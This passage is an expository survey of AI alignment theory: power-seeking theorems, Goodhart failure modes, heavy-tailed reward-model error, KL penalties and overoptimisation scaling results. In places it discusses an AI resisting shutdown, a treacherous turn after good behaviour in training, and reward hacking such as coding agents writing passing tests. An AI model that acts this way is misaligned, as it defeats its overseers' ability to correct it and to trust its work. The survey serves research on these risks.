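More information about the goals can settle whether agents more often prefer A. An agent prefers A whenever the utility of its middle outcome is more than a third of the way from its worst to its best. With independent uniform utilities, this happens two times out of three. Gallow's condition that numbers above and below the average be equally likely also favours A, because it makes agents whose middle outcome is in the bottom third no more common than agents whose middle outcome is in the top third. But it does so by ruling out a population of mostly hard-to-please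 agents, which ignorance about an agent's goals doesn't justify. One may have to say something about what the agent wants before saying which of two situations gives it more useful power.

### Near-absolute power

The difficulty disappears if one of the situations gives the agent absolute power, meaning it can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can then get its best outcome whatever its utilities are, so no other situation can be better for it. Both the easily pleased and the hard-to-please agent get a utility of 1, so neither has reason to prefer option A or option B.

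Real agents can at most come close to absolute power. Suppose an agent can give any one of the three outcomes a probability of 95 per cent, with 2.5 per cent for each of the other two. This near-absolute power is better than option B for any agent with a preference among the outcomes. The agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 still prefers option A, because A rules out its one bad outcome, but choosing near-absolute power would lower its expected utility by only 0.025. If utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution, about 95 per cent of agents prefer near-absolute power to A.

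The limit therefore still applies to near-absolute power to some extent. Tarsney argues by continuity that such power is nearly as attractive as absolute power. That is true of its expected utility, but a small loss can still decide a close choice. As the agent's control improves, the remaining exceptions are situations that let the agent rule out some outcome almost completely, and the agent loses less and less by giving them up.

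An agent might also accept a considerable risk to gain such power. If absolute power is worth 1, failure is worth 0 and the present situation is worth v, the agent will accept any chance of failure below 1 − v. Suppose its present situation gives each of the three outcomes a probability of 1/3. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 would accept up to a two-thirds chance of failure, while an agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 would accept up to a one-third chance. An agent whose present situation is already worth 0.95 would accept at most a 5 per cent chance.

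Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful can't expect anything close to it. In our world, seeking power usually carries risks and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

### Whether the results are true by definition

If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful. Gallow points out that free birthday candles are useful in this sense too, yet nobody predicts that superintelligent machines will carry them. Tarsney addresses this objection because his results for inclusion and interiority are also simple. An agent that chooses optimally is never worse off with more lotteries to choose from.

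He points out that Gallow was discussing power relative to a particular agent's ends, whereas his own relations don't mention ends. He also replies that his results show agents taking risks for power, not just accepting it when there is no risk. That is correct, but any improvement is worth some small risk, including whatever improvement the candles offer. The result would be informative if it showed how large a risk an agent would take, which depends on the agent's goals and how bad failure would be.

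Tarsney's better reply is that his relations cover several of the means on Bostrom's list. A dead agent has no choices left, so its death leads to a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and usually more. Information also adds options. Suppose one box contains x and another contains y, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Without looking, it gets each with probability 1/2. If it looks first, it can get either for certain, and it can still have the even gamble by ignoring what it saw. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing power, because the assumption that they help with every end requires a good deal of idealisation.

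These are substantive claims about the world, and the one about survival depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. In Gallow's grand worlds, "the agent died" and "the agent lived and did nothing" are different outcomes, even if everything else is the same. An agent that stays alive can't bring about the outcome in which it died at that moment, so the outcomes available by surviving no longer include all those available by dying. Inclusion then never holds between two actions. Neither form of interiority holds either, because both require the more powerful situation to offer some probability of every outcome. Only permuted inclusion can still hold, and it guarantees only the weak grade.

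A majority can still favour survival in particular cases. If survival leads to a choice between two worlds and death leads to only one, then by symmetry the world that follows death is the single best in at most a third of cases. But this again counts outcomes, and in Russian roulette such a count can also favour risking death. Tarsney's stronger result about survival therefore requires that the agent not care about having survived as such. This is plausible for a chess robot, but it is still an assumption about the robot's goals.

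Tarsney's incompleteness result is the clearest answer to the charge that power predicts choice by definition. It shows that no measure of power can predict choice for every pair of situations without more information about the agent's goals. If the charge were true, one could always repair the definition when it failed.

### What the results leave out about other agents

Neither Gallow nor Tarsney shows that an agent with random goals would tend to disempower people. Their decision trees contain one decision-maker, and people appear only as chance events or fixed responses to its choices. Gallow notes that people might threaten some of Sia's desires and help with others. A bias towards preserving its desires might lead Sia to resist being shut down and modified, but he sees no general reason why it should also lead Sia to eliminate humanity.

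Tarsney gives an example in which power is not competitive at all. A group of friends orders a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves it to future work to identify when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal.

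He also leaves open how often an agent would seek power when its chance of success is small and failure is costly. He remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. But his results concern agents with randomly generated goals, and he does not argue that real systems will have such goals. An agent might also be averse to seeking power, whatever it could gain. Tarsney suggests that, if we don't know an agent's goals, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power. Developers who train a system to accept limits are trying to make the aversion more likely, and we cannot use either model to estimate how well they will succeed.

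## Four ways a proxy fails: the Goodhart taxonomy

The theorems about power concern what an agent will do in pursuit of its goal, while Goodhart's law concerns what the designer gets when that goal is only a proxy for what she wants. In a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the researcher Scott Garrabrant proposed that at least four mechanisms can make a proxy fail under optimisation, which he called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

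*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) develops Garrabrant's post into a paper. Its model has a set of possible states, each with a true value and a proxy value. The designer sees only the proxy value, so she allows the states where it is above some threshold. She selects harder by raising the threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between the proxy and the true objective collapse. The paper offers no remedies, so the ones below come from the post.

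### Regressional failure

Choosing the option with the highest proxy value also selects for whatever makes the proxy differ from the true objective. Height helps in basketball, for example, but Garrabrant notes that the best player was only 6 feet 3 inches, and that a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good.

Manheim and Garrabrant write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is a normally distributed error. To calculate the expected true value for a given proxy reading, we also need a distribution for G. Suppose G is also normal and independent of X, and both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If an option has a proxy reading of 4, then G and X add up to 4. Since they have the same distribution, each contributes 2 on average, so the expected true value is 2.

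Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. When both averages are 0, it is

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X))

For normal variables, the best prediction of G from M is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Because X is independent of G, that covariance is Var(G). If the error X has three times the variance of the true objective G, a reading of M = 4 implies an expected G of 1. If X has a third of G's variance, the expected G is 3.

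The reading exaggerates the true value, but the slope is always positive, so a higher reading is still better. With equal variances, a reading of 8 implies an expected true value of 4. The table shows what happens when a designer compares more and more options and takes the one with the highest proxy value.

| Options compared | Proxy value of the one chosen | Its expected true value | Expected true value of the best option |
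|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

She always gets about 71 per cent of what she would have got if she had seen the true values, and comparing more options never makes her result worse.

Garrabrant calls regressional failure by far the most benign of the four, and the hardest to avoid. He advises choosing the option with the highest proxy value anyway, and finding a proxy that correlates better with the true objective if possible. A designer who also wants to know how good her choice is can correct the proxy value with the formula, or check it against a second proxy with independent error. Machine learning researchers make this kind of check when they test a model on data they kept out of its training.

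The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this isn't Goodhart's law, because the proxy was imperfect before anyone optimised it and is no worse at the top of the range. The objection is mostly right. In the equal-variance example, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.71 across all options but only about 0.27 among those with readings above 4. The correlation falls because the remaining readings are close together, but half the reading is still as good an estimate of the true value as before. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation approaches zero only extremely slowly as selection tightens.

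### Extremal failure

States with an extreme proxy value may differ greatly from the ordinary states in which people observed the proxy working. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk, so a basketball coach who extrapolated his skill from his height would have been badly wrong.

Garrabrant's mathematical example starts with two correlated normal variables and removes every point outside a circle. We can apply this to the equal-variance case by allowing only states where M² + G² is at most 25. At a reading of M = 3, the true value G can be anything from −4 to 4, so the limit hardly matters. At M = 5, G can only be 0.

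| Proxy reading | Expected true value without the limit | Expected true value with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.89 |
| 4.9 | 2.45 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0 |

Selecting for higher readings helps until the reading is about 4, but selecting further loses nearly all of the gain. Fewer than one state in 500 has a reading above 4, so a designer with a modest sample would see a reliable proxy and no sign that it fails at higher readings.

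Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of extremal failure. In *model insufficiency*, the designer's proxy is a simplification that works in the range she observed, such as a straight line fitted to a nearly straight part of a curve. In a *change of regime*, even a correct account of the observed range fails outside it because the system behaves differently there. One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

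As a remedy, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not one so high that it lies far outside the conditions in which the designer learned the proxy. One method is quantilisation, which picks at random from, say, the top tenth of options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. The designer still has to choose the fraction, and the right choice depends on where the relation between the proxy and the goal changes.

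### Causal failure

Causal failure requires the designer to intervene, whereas in the earlier failures she only chose among states that already existed. If the proxy is correlated with the true objective but doesn't cause it, raising the proxy may have no effect on the objective. Garrabrant's example is someone who wants to be taller, notices that basketball players are tall, and takes up basketball.

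In the equal-variance model, a designer who finds an option with a reading of 4 can expect a true value of 2. If she instead raises an average option's reading from 0 to 4 by changing only the error, the expected true value stays at 0. Garrabrant uses this contrast to test for causal failure, which disappears when one only selects a state with a high proxy value.

Manheim and Garrabrant draw three causal diagrams, which differ in where the designer intervenes:

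- **On a shared cause.** A teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skills, which affect their scores on two different tests. The scores then correlate less, because the remaining differences between pupils have other causes.
- **On a link between the true objective and the proxy.** Warming a thermostat's sensor by hand changes its reading but not the temperature of the room.
- **On the proxy itself.** A teacher changes the pupils' marks, which teaches them nothing.

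In the first case, the pupils may do better on both tests. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that the overall outcome need not be worse, so their definition of a Goodhart effect can cover cases that harm no one.

The paper attributes causal failures to a mistaken or missing understanding of causes, or to a lack of foresight. This is more convincing than its earlier claim that causal failure doesn't require the designer to misunderstand anything. The example it gives for that claim is windmills that slow the wind in their area, but a planner who knew how much they would slow it could allow for that when deciding how many to build.

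Garrabrant recommends using the proxy to choose among states rather than intervening to raise it. If the designer has to intervene, he recommends first checking that the proxy causes the true objective. In 2017 he couldn't think of a good example of this failure involving AI. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives one from coding agents. Good tests usually accompany careful development, but a language model told to add unit tests can write passing tests without developing the code carefully.

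### Adversarial failure

The last class requires a second agent with its own goal. Optimising a proxy gives that agent a reason to tie high proxy values to that goal. Aspiring professional basketball players, for instance, might lie about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind the original law, and that view fits Goodhart's own explanation that people change their behaviour to meet a target.

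In Manheim and Garrabrant's first model, the agent acts before the designer. Her proxy is again her true objective plus an error X. The agent knows this and selects for states in which its own goal multiplied by X is high. Suppose its goal and X can each be +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and both are independent of the designer's true objective. The agent keeps the states where the product is +1, so its goal and X are either both +1 or both −1. If the designer then chooses between one state of each kind, and the two have the same true value, she takes the one where X is +1 because its proxy is higher. The agent's goal is also +1 in that state.

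In this small example the designer loses nothing, because the agent's goal doesn't conflict with hers. Garrabrant's post adds the conflict by assuming that both goals depend on the same resources. Over the full set of states, the agent's goal and the product it selects for have zero correlation only if X averages zero. The paper incorrectly says that this holds whatever the average of X.

The paper's other kind of adversarial failure is the cobra effect, in which the designer creates the incentive herself. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to claim it.

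Garrabrant also puts the treacherous turn in this class. The proxy is good behaviour in training, where the AI system is too weak to take over, and the true objective is good behaviour forever.

Garrabrant offers little remedy for adversarial failure. A designer can keep her proxy secret from ordinary adversaries, but he doubts this would work against a superintelligent one. Another idea is to use a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that adversaries have no room to add anything. For example, someone who wants to reach Mars might ask only for the fastest route, hoping that a plan with a hidden agenda would be slower. Garrabrant says this is not a good plan. The fastest route might also accelerate hard enough to kill the passengers, which is an extremal failure.

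### How formal the classes are

The paper contains nine numbered equations and no theorems. Only the regressional equation can be used to predict how selection affects the true value, and this requires adding a distribution for the true objective.

The equation for model insufficiency sets the proxy equal to the true objective plus a term that depends on the state. Every proxy fits this equation, since the term can be the difference between the two. Model insufficiency differs from other errors in that the term is small in states the designer has examined and large elsewhere, but the paper states this only in words.

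The paper models a change of regime by setting the true value G to M + x when the proxy M is at most a, and to M + y when M is above a. If x and y are fixed numbers, G jumps once, at a, and then rises with M as before. With a = 5, x = 0 and y = −3, proxy values of 5, 6 and 9 correspond to true values of 5, 3 and 6. A designer who selected for proxy values above 8 would therefore do better than one who stopped at 5, unlike the coach who recruited Wadlow.

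The paper presents the causal cases as diagrams with a sentence or two about each. It again relies on words to distinguish two cobra effects, according to whether the agent alters the causal structure or only selects among states. Both have the same equation, in which the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the designer's proxy.

The classes also overlap. Manheim and Garrabrant say that several often occur together, and they describe adversarial failures as other agents causing the earlier kinds. The boundary between regressional and extremal failure can be unclear too, as the patrol robot with the faulty sensor shows. It stays in the lab because the sensor overstates the value of being there, which fits the verbal definition of regressional failure. But if its owner has compared only switching off with going back and forth, the proxy fails in a case she hasn't observed, which sounds extremal.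 The same robot with the same reward can therefore fall into either class, depending on what she has observed.

It is equally uncertain whether the list is complete. Garrabrant wrote that there are "at least" four classes. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* points out that some classes are defined in statistical terms while the adversarial class refers to agents, which makes it hard to prove that the classes are mutually exclusive or exhaustive. According to the post, though, this may be the best anyone can do.

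### Later versions

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, divides single-agent failures into regressional failure, the two forms of extremal failure, and causal failure. He calls this list complete but doesn't prove it. He replaces the adversarial class with five multi-agent failures: accidental steering, coordination failure, adversarial misalignment, false or filtered inputs, and the takeover of another agent's goal.

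Accidental steering is a useful addition because it doesn't require any agent to be hostile. Suppose a proxy works up to a threshold of 10 and three agents each push it up by 4. None of them could cause a failure alone, but together they push it to 12. In Manheim's model, the relation between proxy and goal reverses beyond the threshold, so further optimisation does harm. This reversal captures extremal failure better than the jump in the earlier paper.

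Another revision, Mateusz's *goodhart typology via structure function and randomness*, starts from what the designer got wrong. It assumes that she has a causal diagram of her situation and can be wrong about which variables affect which (structure), how much they do so (function), or the chance elements (randomness). Causal failure is then an error of structure, and extremal failure is one kind of error of function. Adversarial failure occurs when the world has changed since she learned the diagram. This typology has a better argument for completeness, because structure, function and randomness make up the whole diagram. It fits regressional failure less well, because the post attributes that failure to an intervention that affects the measurement directly, whereas in Garrabrant's version choosing among noisy readings is enough.

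Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, classify failures of language models by what the model exploits: surface features such as length, shortcuts that look like sound reasoning, the weaknesses of a judge, or the testing environment. This helps engineers know where to look, but one category can include failures from several of the original classes, since a model could exploit length for regressional, extremal or causal reasons.

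Papers that use Garrabrant's terms sometimes change their meanings. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) describes regressional failure as a correlation that breaks at the optimum, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* describes it as a correlation that degrades under optimisation pressure. But in the normal-error model, the expected true value keeps rising under optimisation pressure. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) follows that model and treats a noticeable fall in the true score as a sign that something other than regressional failure is involved.

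### What a class leaves open

A designer can't tell from the class of a failure how much she will lose. In the earlier two-attribute example, the proxy omitted an attribute that two people valued, and one person's loss had no limit while the other's was less than a third. Gao and colleagues liken such omissions to extremal failure, so both losses would have the same label. Likewise, regressional failure is benign in the calculation above because of an assumption about how the errors are distributed, and that assumption isn't part of the verbal definition.

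She also can't tell from the class when to stop. Gao and colleagues studied this with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. They used a large reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones on its verdicts to serve as proxies. When they generated many answers and chose the one that a proxy scored highest, the true score, given by the large model, at first rose with the number of answers and later fell. It followed the curve d(α − βd), where d measures how far selection had moved the answers from the original model's usual output.

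Gao and colleagues interpret the amount by which α falls short of the proxy score's slope as regressional failure, and attribute β mostly to extremal failure. They expect causal failure to look much like regressional failure in such data, and consider their models too weak for adversarial failure. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), so a designer who wants to stop there needs both α and β, which Gao and colleagues obtained by fitting the curve to their measurements.

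## How the tail of the proxy's error decides the outcome

With normal errors, a designer who picks the option with the highest proxy value never loses by comparing more options. This result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The proxy is again M = G + X, where G is the true value and X is the discrepancy, or error. The designer now keeps only options whose proxy value is above a cut-off. To pass a cut-off of 8, an option with a true value of 0 needs an error above 8, while one with a true value of 1 needs an error above 7. The table shows how many times more likely the better option is to pass.

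| Distribution of the error | Cut-off 2 | Cut-off 4 | Cut-off 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, variance 1 | 7.0 | 43 | 2,057 |
| Exponential, average 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, chance 1/x³ of exceeding x | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

When errors are normal, a small advantage in true value multiplies the chance of passing the cut-off by a larger factor as the cut-off rises. With power-law errors, this factor shrinks, because an error above 8 is nearly as common as one above 7. Exponential errors are the boundary between these two cases, and distributions with thicker tails than any exponential are called heavy-tailed.

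### Weak and strong forms

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study how the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the top-scoring options changes as the designer keeps fewer of them. In the *weak* form of Goodhart's law, this correlation approaches zero and further optimisation is useless, while in the *strong* form it becomes negative and further optimisation is harmful.

Normally distributed errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. If the error's standard deviation is a tenth of the true value's, the correlation between the proxy and the true value remains substantial until the designer keeps fewer than roughly one option in 5 × 10²¹.

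With exponential errors, raising the cut-off can stop helping much sooner. Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error averages 1. Every cut-off above 1 then gives the same expected true value, 0.58, compared with 0.5 for an option picked at random.

Suppose the true values are the same but the error follows a power law. The error is always at least 0.1, and its chance of exceeding any larger x is (0.1/x)³. The proxy looks excellent, with a correlation of 0.96 with true value across all options.

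| Cut-off on the proxy | Share of options kept | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.85 | 30% | 0.84 |
| 1.07 | 8% | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.18% | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.0006% | 0.55 |

Stricter selection raises the expected true value until the designer keeps only about the top 8 per cent. If she selects more strictly than that, the expected true value gradually falls back to 0.5, its value without selection.

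The negative correlation arises because power-law errors that pass a higher threshold tend to exceed it by more. In this example, errors above x exceed x by x/2 on average. An option with a true value of 0 needs an error of 1.5 to pass a cut-off of 1.5, so the options with this true value that pass have an average proxy value of 2.25. Options with a true value of 1 need an error of only 0.5, and those that pass average 1.75. The highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation can get as low as −½.

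They also suggest a rule of thumb for when to stop. If the correlation across all options is ρ, the designer should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of them, which is about half when ρ is 0.9. The rule is very rough. In the example above, she would stop with 30 per cent of the options left and an expected true value of 0.84, when she could have reached 0.92.

If the true value also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. When the true value's tail is thicker, extreme proxy values mostly come from extreme true values, and the correlation approaches 1. When the error's tail is thicker, El-Mhamdi and Hoang state that the correlation is negative, but this does not always follow from their formula. If the density of the true value falls as g^(−γ) and that of the error as x^(−β), the constant they take to be positive is positive only when γ exceeds β by more than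 1. When γ exceeds β by less than 1, the correlation approaches zero from above and the expected true value keeps growing, because rare options with enormous true values still raise the average.

### Errors that depend on the true value

These results assume that the error is independent of the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They call a case "strong" only if optimising the proxy drives the true value to its minimum, and "benign" if the correlation between the proxy and the true value vanishes but the true value still rises to its maximum.

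When the true value and the error are jointly normal and the true value has the larger variance, the result is always benign. Dependence between the two changes only how fast the expected true value rises with the cut-off. If the true value has variance 1 and the error has variance ¼, the expected true value rises by 0.8 for each unit of the cut-off when they are independent, by 0.68 when their covariance is 0.4, and by 1.33 when it is −0.4.

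The other example is much worse. The true value has an exponential distribution, with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error is at least 1, and for an option with true value g, the chance that it exceeds x is exp(−g(x² − 1)), so worse options tend to have larger errors. Across all options, the chance of an error above x is 1/x².

A proxy value above 20 nearly always comes from an error of about that size, and an error that large is plausible only if g is tiny. The expected true value among such options is about 1/400. If the error were independent of the true value, with the same 1/x² tail, the expected true value would return to its average of 1, and choosing options with extreme proxy values would be no better than choosing at random. Because the error depends on the true value, choosing them selects the worst options.

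In this example, a thinner tail makes the outcome worse. Replacing x² with x³ gives the error a 1/x³ tail and lowers the expected true value above a cut-off of 30 from about 1/900 to about 1/27,000. Large errors become rarer overall, so a large error is even stronger evidence of a very low true value.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both tails are light, but they prove this only for jointly normal variables. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a counterexample in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The true value is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error has a light tail and averages zero at every true value.

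An ordinary option with a large error is then much more common than an exceptional option. Among options whose proxy value exceeds a cut-off, the expected true value is about 0.74 for a cut-off of 1 and about 0.32 for a cut-off of 4, then climbs towards 1 as the cut-off rises further. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which is a mistake because higher cut-offs favour the better of the ordinary options. Their point still holds, because with an independent normal error the expected true value would grow without limit.

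El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that dependence between the error and the true value can even drive the expected true value to minus infinity. In their construction, the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but its tail is thickest at the worst true values. A designer who checked the error's mean and variance at each true value would find nothing wrong.

### The KL penalty

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, meaning the model as it was before this training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

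KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

where Q(x) is the base model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the trained model's. This is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier training has made each one. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the one with the highest score costs about 5.9 nats.

The training objective is the average proxy reward minus β × KL, so a smaller β means a looser penalty. The policy that maximises this objective multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by e^(M/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Since M = G + X, the multiplier is e^(G/β) × e^(X/β). If the error X is independent of the true value G, the factor e^(X/β) has no effect on the distribution of true values. Loosening the penalty then moves the model towards better answers, however large the error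 becomes.

If the true value and the error are independent normal variables with variance 1, both average 1/β and the KL divergence is 1/β². Halving β therefore doubles the average true value. This example illustrates the reassuring half of the results in *Catastrophic Goodhart*.

Kwa and colleagues state the result for every light-tailed error, but the argument requires a tail thinner than every exponential. Suppose the true value and the error X are both exponential, with averages of 1 and 2. As β falls towards 2, the average true value rises only from 1 to 2. When β is 2 or less, no best policy exists because the average of e^(X/β) is infinite.

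### How a heavy tail defeats the penalty

If the error is heavy-tailed, that average is infinite for every β. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then have as high a proxy reward as you like with almost no KL divergence from the base model. Suppose again that the chance of a base model answer having an error above x is 1/x³, and that a policy draws a share 10/t of its answers from those with errors above some large threshold t. These answers have an average error of 1.5t, so they raise the overall average error by about 15 whatever t is.

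| Threshold t | Base model's share above t | New policy's share above t | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |

The KL divergence falls because the new policy departs from the original less and less often, and the logarithm grows too slowly to offset this. Raising the mean of a normal error with the same variance by 15 would require a divergence of at least 150 nats.

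In the last row, 999 answers in 1,000 are like the base model's. The average true value can't move far unless the remaining answer is extraordinarily good or bad, and a companion theorem rules this out when the true value is light-tailed. The proxy reward therefore grows without limit while the true value stays at the base model's level. This argument does not require independence, and it carries over to language models because a model that writes one token at a time can reproduce any reweighting of complete answers.

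The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Training on sampled answers might never include one that occurs once in a billion. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, and the true value possibly with them. They are more worried about developers who hold KL at a fixed level. Once the proxy reward is large, the model can raise it further by making its errors more severe while the quality of its other answers falls. They support this with a toy model rather than a proof.

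The problem can also arise without KL, when a designer keeps only the answers above a cut-off. Kwa and colleagues prove that the expected true value then returns to its original average if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently thicker tail. For two power laws, their condition requires γ to exceed β by more than 1, the same margin as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula.

One remedy is to cap the reward, since a bounded error has no tail. But some true objectives are heavy-tailed, and a capped reward gives a stock-trading agent no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

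*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces KL with the Rényi divergence. The order-2 version averages the multiples themselves and then takes the logarithm, so a few answers that have become millions of times likelier dominate the result. The three policies in the table have order-2 divergences of 9.2, 11.5 and 13.8 nats, so the penalty on the trick increases as t grows. The paper's guarantee covers tails that fall off like exp(−x^θ), which can be thicker than an exponential but are thinner than a power law. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on a reward model, the higher-order penalty kept the proxy closer to the true reward than KL did.

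### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B. The scores looked roughly normally distributed, except that Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

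They also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring sequence got 2.24, compared with the chat model's average of 0.33, but the chat model was astronomically unlikely to produce it. A policy that used the sequence 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and raise the average score by about 0.02.

This is fair but incomplete evidence that these two models were not in the regime of the table above. A sample of 16,000 is too small to show what happens once in a billion answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Nobody had the true values needed to calculate the error, so the measurements cover only the proxy's scores. A light-tailed proxy usually means a light-tailed error, but heavy tails in the error and the true value could cancel.

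The finding makes it puzzling that the true reward fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, because independent errors with thin enough tails should never cause that. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true quality, since answers with very high errors may have features that people dislike. But they can't rule out that the OpenAI-trained reward models in those experiments had heavier tails.

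### Over-optimisation curves since 2022

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the reward model that supplied the true scores had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Under reinforcement learning, it followed d(α − β log d). β is a fitted constant, not the strength of a penalty. They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

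Larger proxies and more training data reduced the decline in true score. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point.

In these experiments, the KL penalty did not raise the true score that the policy reached at a given distance. It did raise the proxy score at that distance, which widened the gap between the two. A stronger penalty made the true score level off sooner, as stopping the training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that these results could be sensitive to their training settings.

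Later work partly supports these results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one. This is compatible with the earlier finding on the penalty if training without it ran past the peak. When the researchers first fine-tuned the reward model to be pessimistic, the policy did better without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty had been compensating for the proxy's overestimates.

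The most careful recent measurement is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores, and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The study measured the highest true score each proxy could achieve when choosing among up to 8,192 answers.

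This peak grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and the plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, so those data barely distinguish the two. The square-root formula's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The pattern persisted when added noise changed about a third of the labels.

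Aouad and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the gain. If true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the limit is about σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log N), where K is the permitted KL divergence and N is the number of comparisons. With 300,000 comparisons, permitting a divergence of more than about 13 nats would not raise this limit, even if every comparison were relevant to every prompt. A developer can therefore use the amount of data she has to decide how much divergence to permit. The theory accounts for how high the true reward peaks but not for its later fall, because the proxy they construct to approach the limit makes the best possible use of the data, and optimising such a proxy never lowers the true reward on average.

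The true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overstates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly. It also describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

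### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Much recent training replaces the learned reward model with a verifier, a program that checks an answer and often gives a reward of only 0 or 1. A bounded reward can't have a heavy-tailed error, so the results about tails don't predict failure here. The outcome depends on which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compares two kinds of faulty verifier on a set of school maths problems, using a model with about a billion parameters. With a correct verifier, training raised accuracy from 18.3 to 44.4 per cent. When the verifier randomly reversed its verdict 10 per cent of the time, two training runs achieved 91 and 106 per cent of that gain. This is expected, since a right answer still earned 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1.

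A verifier that checked only the answer's format did much worse. The model produced the right format 97 per cent of the time, but its accuracy rose only a third as much as with the correct verifier. This verifier gave full marks to well-formatted wrong answers, whereas one with random errors still scores right answers higher on average.

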